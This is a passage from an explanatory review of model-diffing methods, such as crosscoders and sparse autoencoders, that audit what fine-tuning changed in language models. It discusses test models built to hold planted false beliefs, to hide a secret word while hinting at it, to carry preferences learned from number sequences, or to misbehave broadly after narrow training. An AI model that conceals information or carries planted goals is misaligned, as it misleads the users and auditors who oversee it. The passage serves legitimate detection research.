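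Kassem and colleagues also generated text that brings out the differences between the models. They had each model answer prompts from a general collection, then ran both models on both sets of answers. This text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. By default they also included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor might not have, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

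They tested the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and one had learned to hide a particular word while giving hints about it. Another had picked up a preference from seemingly unrelated number sequences. Others misbehaved broadly after training on narrow sets of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. For each model, the researchers selected the three latents with the most extreme decoder norms and tested them by steering. They report reliably finding latents that controlled the inserted behaviour.

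The method did better than others based on sparse autoencoders and about as well as one that doesn't use a dictionary. Success on these models is limited evidence that a dictionary is accurate, because a researcher can find the behaviour without one.

Researchers also can't work out which features changed just from knowing the inserted behaviour. Fine-tuning might change one feature or fifty, and it may have unintended side effects. If a latent is unrelated to the inserted behaviour, the researcher can't tell whether it is a mistake or a real side effect, so precision is uncertain. Recall is uncertain too, because finding one relevant latent doesn't show how many others the method missed. A second model fine-tuned on similar but harmless data would help identify the side effects, since latents that appear in both comparisons probably reflect fine-tuning in general.

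The feature behind the behaviour may also exist in the base model. Kassem and colleagues also steered the base model with the directions they found, because earlier work had shown that some directions for misbehaviour exist before fine-tuning and become active more reliably afterwards. Such a feature is shared under the definition used for planted pairs. A method that labelled it shared would be right, but a test based on the inserted behaviour would count that label as a failure.

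### How realistic the toy assumptions are

Planted models are simpler than real ones, so how well they predict real models depends on the result. Complete Shrinkage follows from the L1 loss whenever a feature is sufficiently weak in one model, regardless of how the other features are arranged, and it also appeared in Gemma. But the share of exclusive features that a crosscoder recovers depends on the planted frequencies and strengths and the size of the dictionary, so there is no reason to expect the same percentage in Llama.

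The assumption that activations are sums of feature directions holds only approximately. In the toy generator, everything except a little noise is a sum of planted directions. The crosscoder for Llama and Qwen left 18% of the variance unexplained. Some of this may come from features that didn't fit into the dictionary, and some may not consist of separate directions. Treating unexplained variance as noise isn't safe, because in Gemma the unexplained part had a large effect on the output.

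Liu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that features are uncorrelated. They expect their qualitative conclusions to hold when features occur together, but they haven't tested this. They also assume that different systems pack their features differently, though they mention as a partial counterexample that some types of visual cell, such as those selective for faces, recur across individuals and species. If artificial networks also pack their features in similar ways, comparing raw activations will understate how much they share by less than the theory suggests. Longon and colleagues could inspect how features were packed in their toy networks but not in the ImageNet classifiers.

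The evidence that real models satisfy the sparsity assumption depends partly on a crosscoder setting. For 131,072 features with 200 active at once, the compressed-sensing rule requires about 1,300 dimensions, well below the 4,096 in Llama and Qwen. But Jiralerspong and Bricken chose the figure of 200 for their crosscoder rather than measuring it in the models. With a million features and 1,000 active at once, the rule would require about 6,900 dimensions, and recovery might be impossible. A builder can cover both possibilities by testing planted pairs on both sides of the threshold.

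Toy models also simplify what it means for a feature to be exclusive. When a builder sets a feature's direction in model B to zero, and the feature is independent of the others, B has no information about it. Real models rarely lack all information about a feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that the Party-alignment latent in Qwen doesn't imply that Llama has no representation of the concept. They claim only that Qwen's direction for it affects Qwen's output and has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Even that claim depends on how well their map translates between the two models.

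The kinds-only model described earlier was built to illustrate this distinction. It has no "animal" feature, but it can detect every animal by combining the four kinds. A method would be correct to report "animal" as a feature exclusive to the other model, but an auditor could wrongly infer from this that the kinds-only model can't recognise animals.
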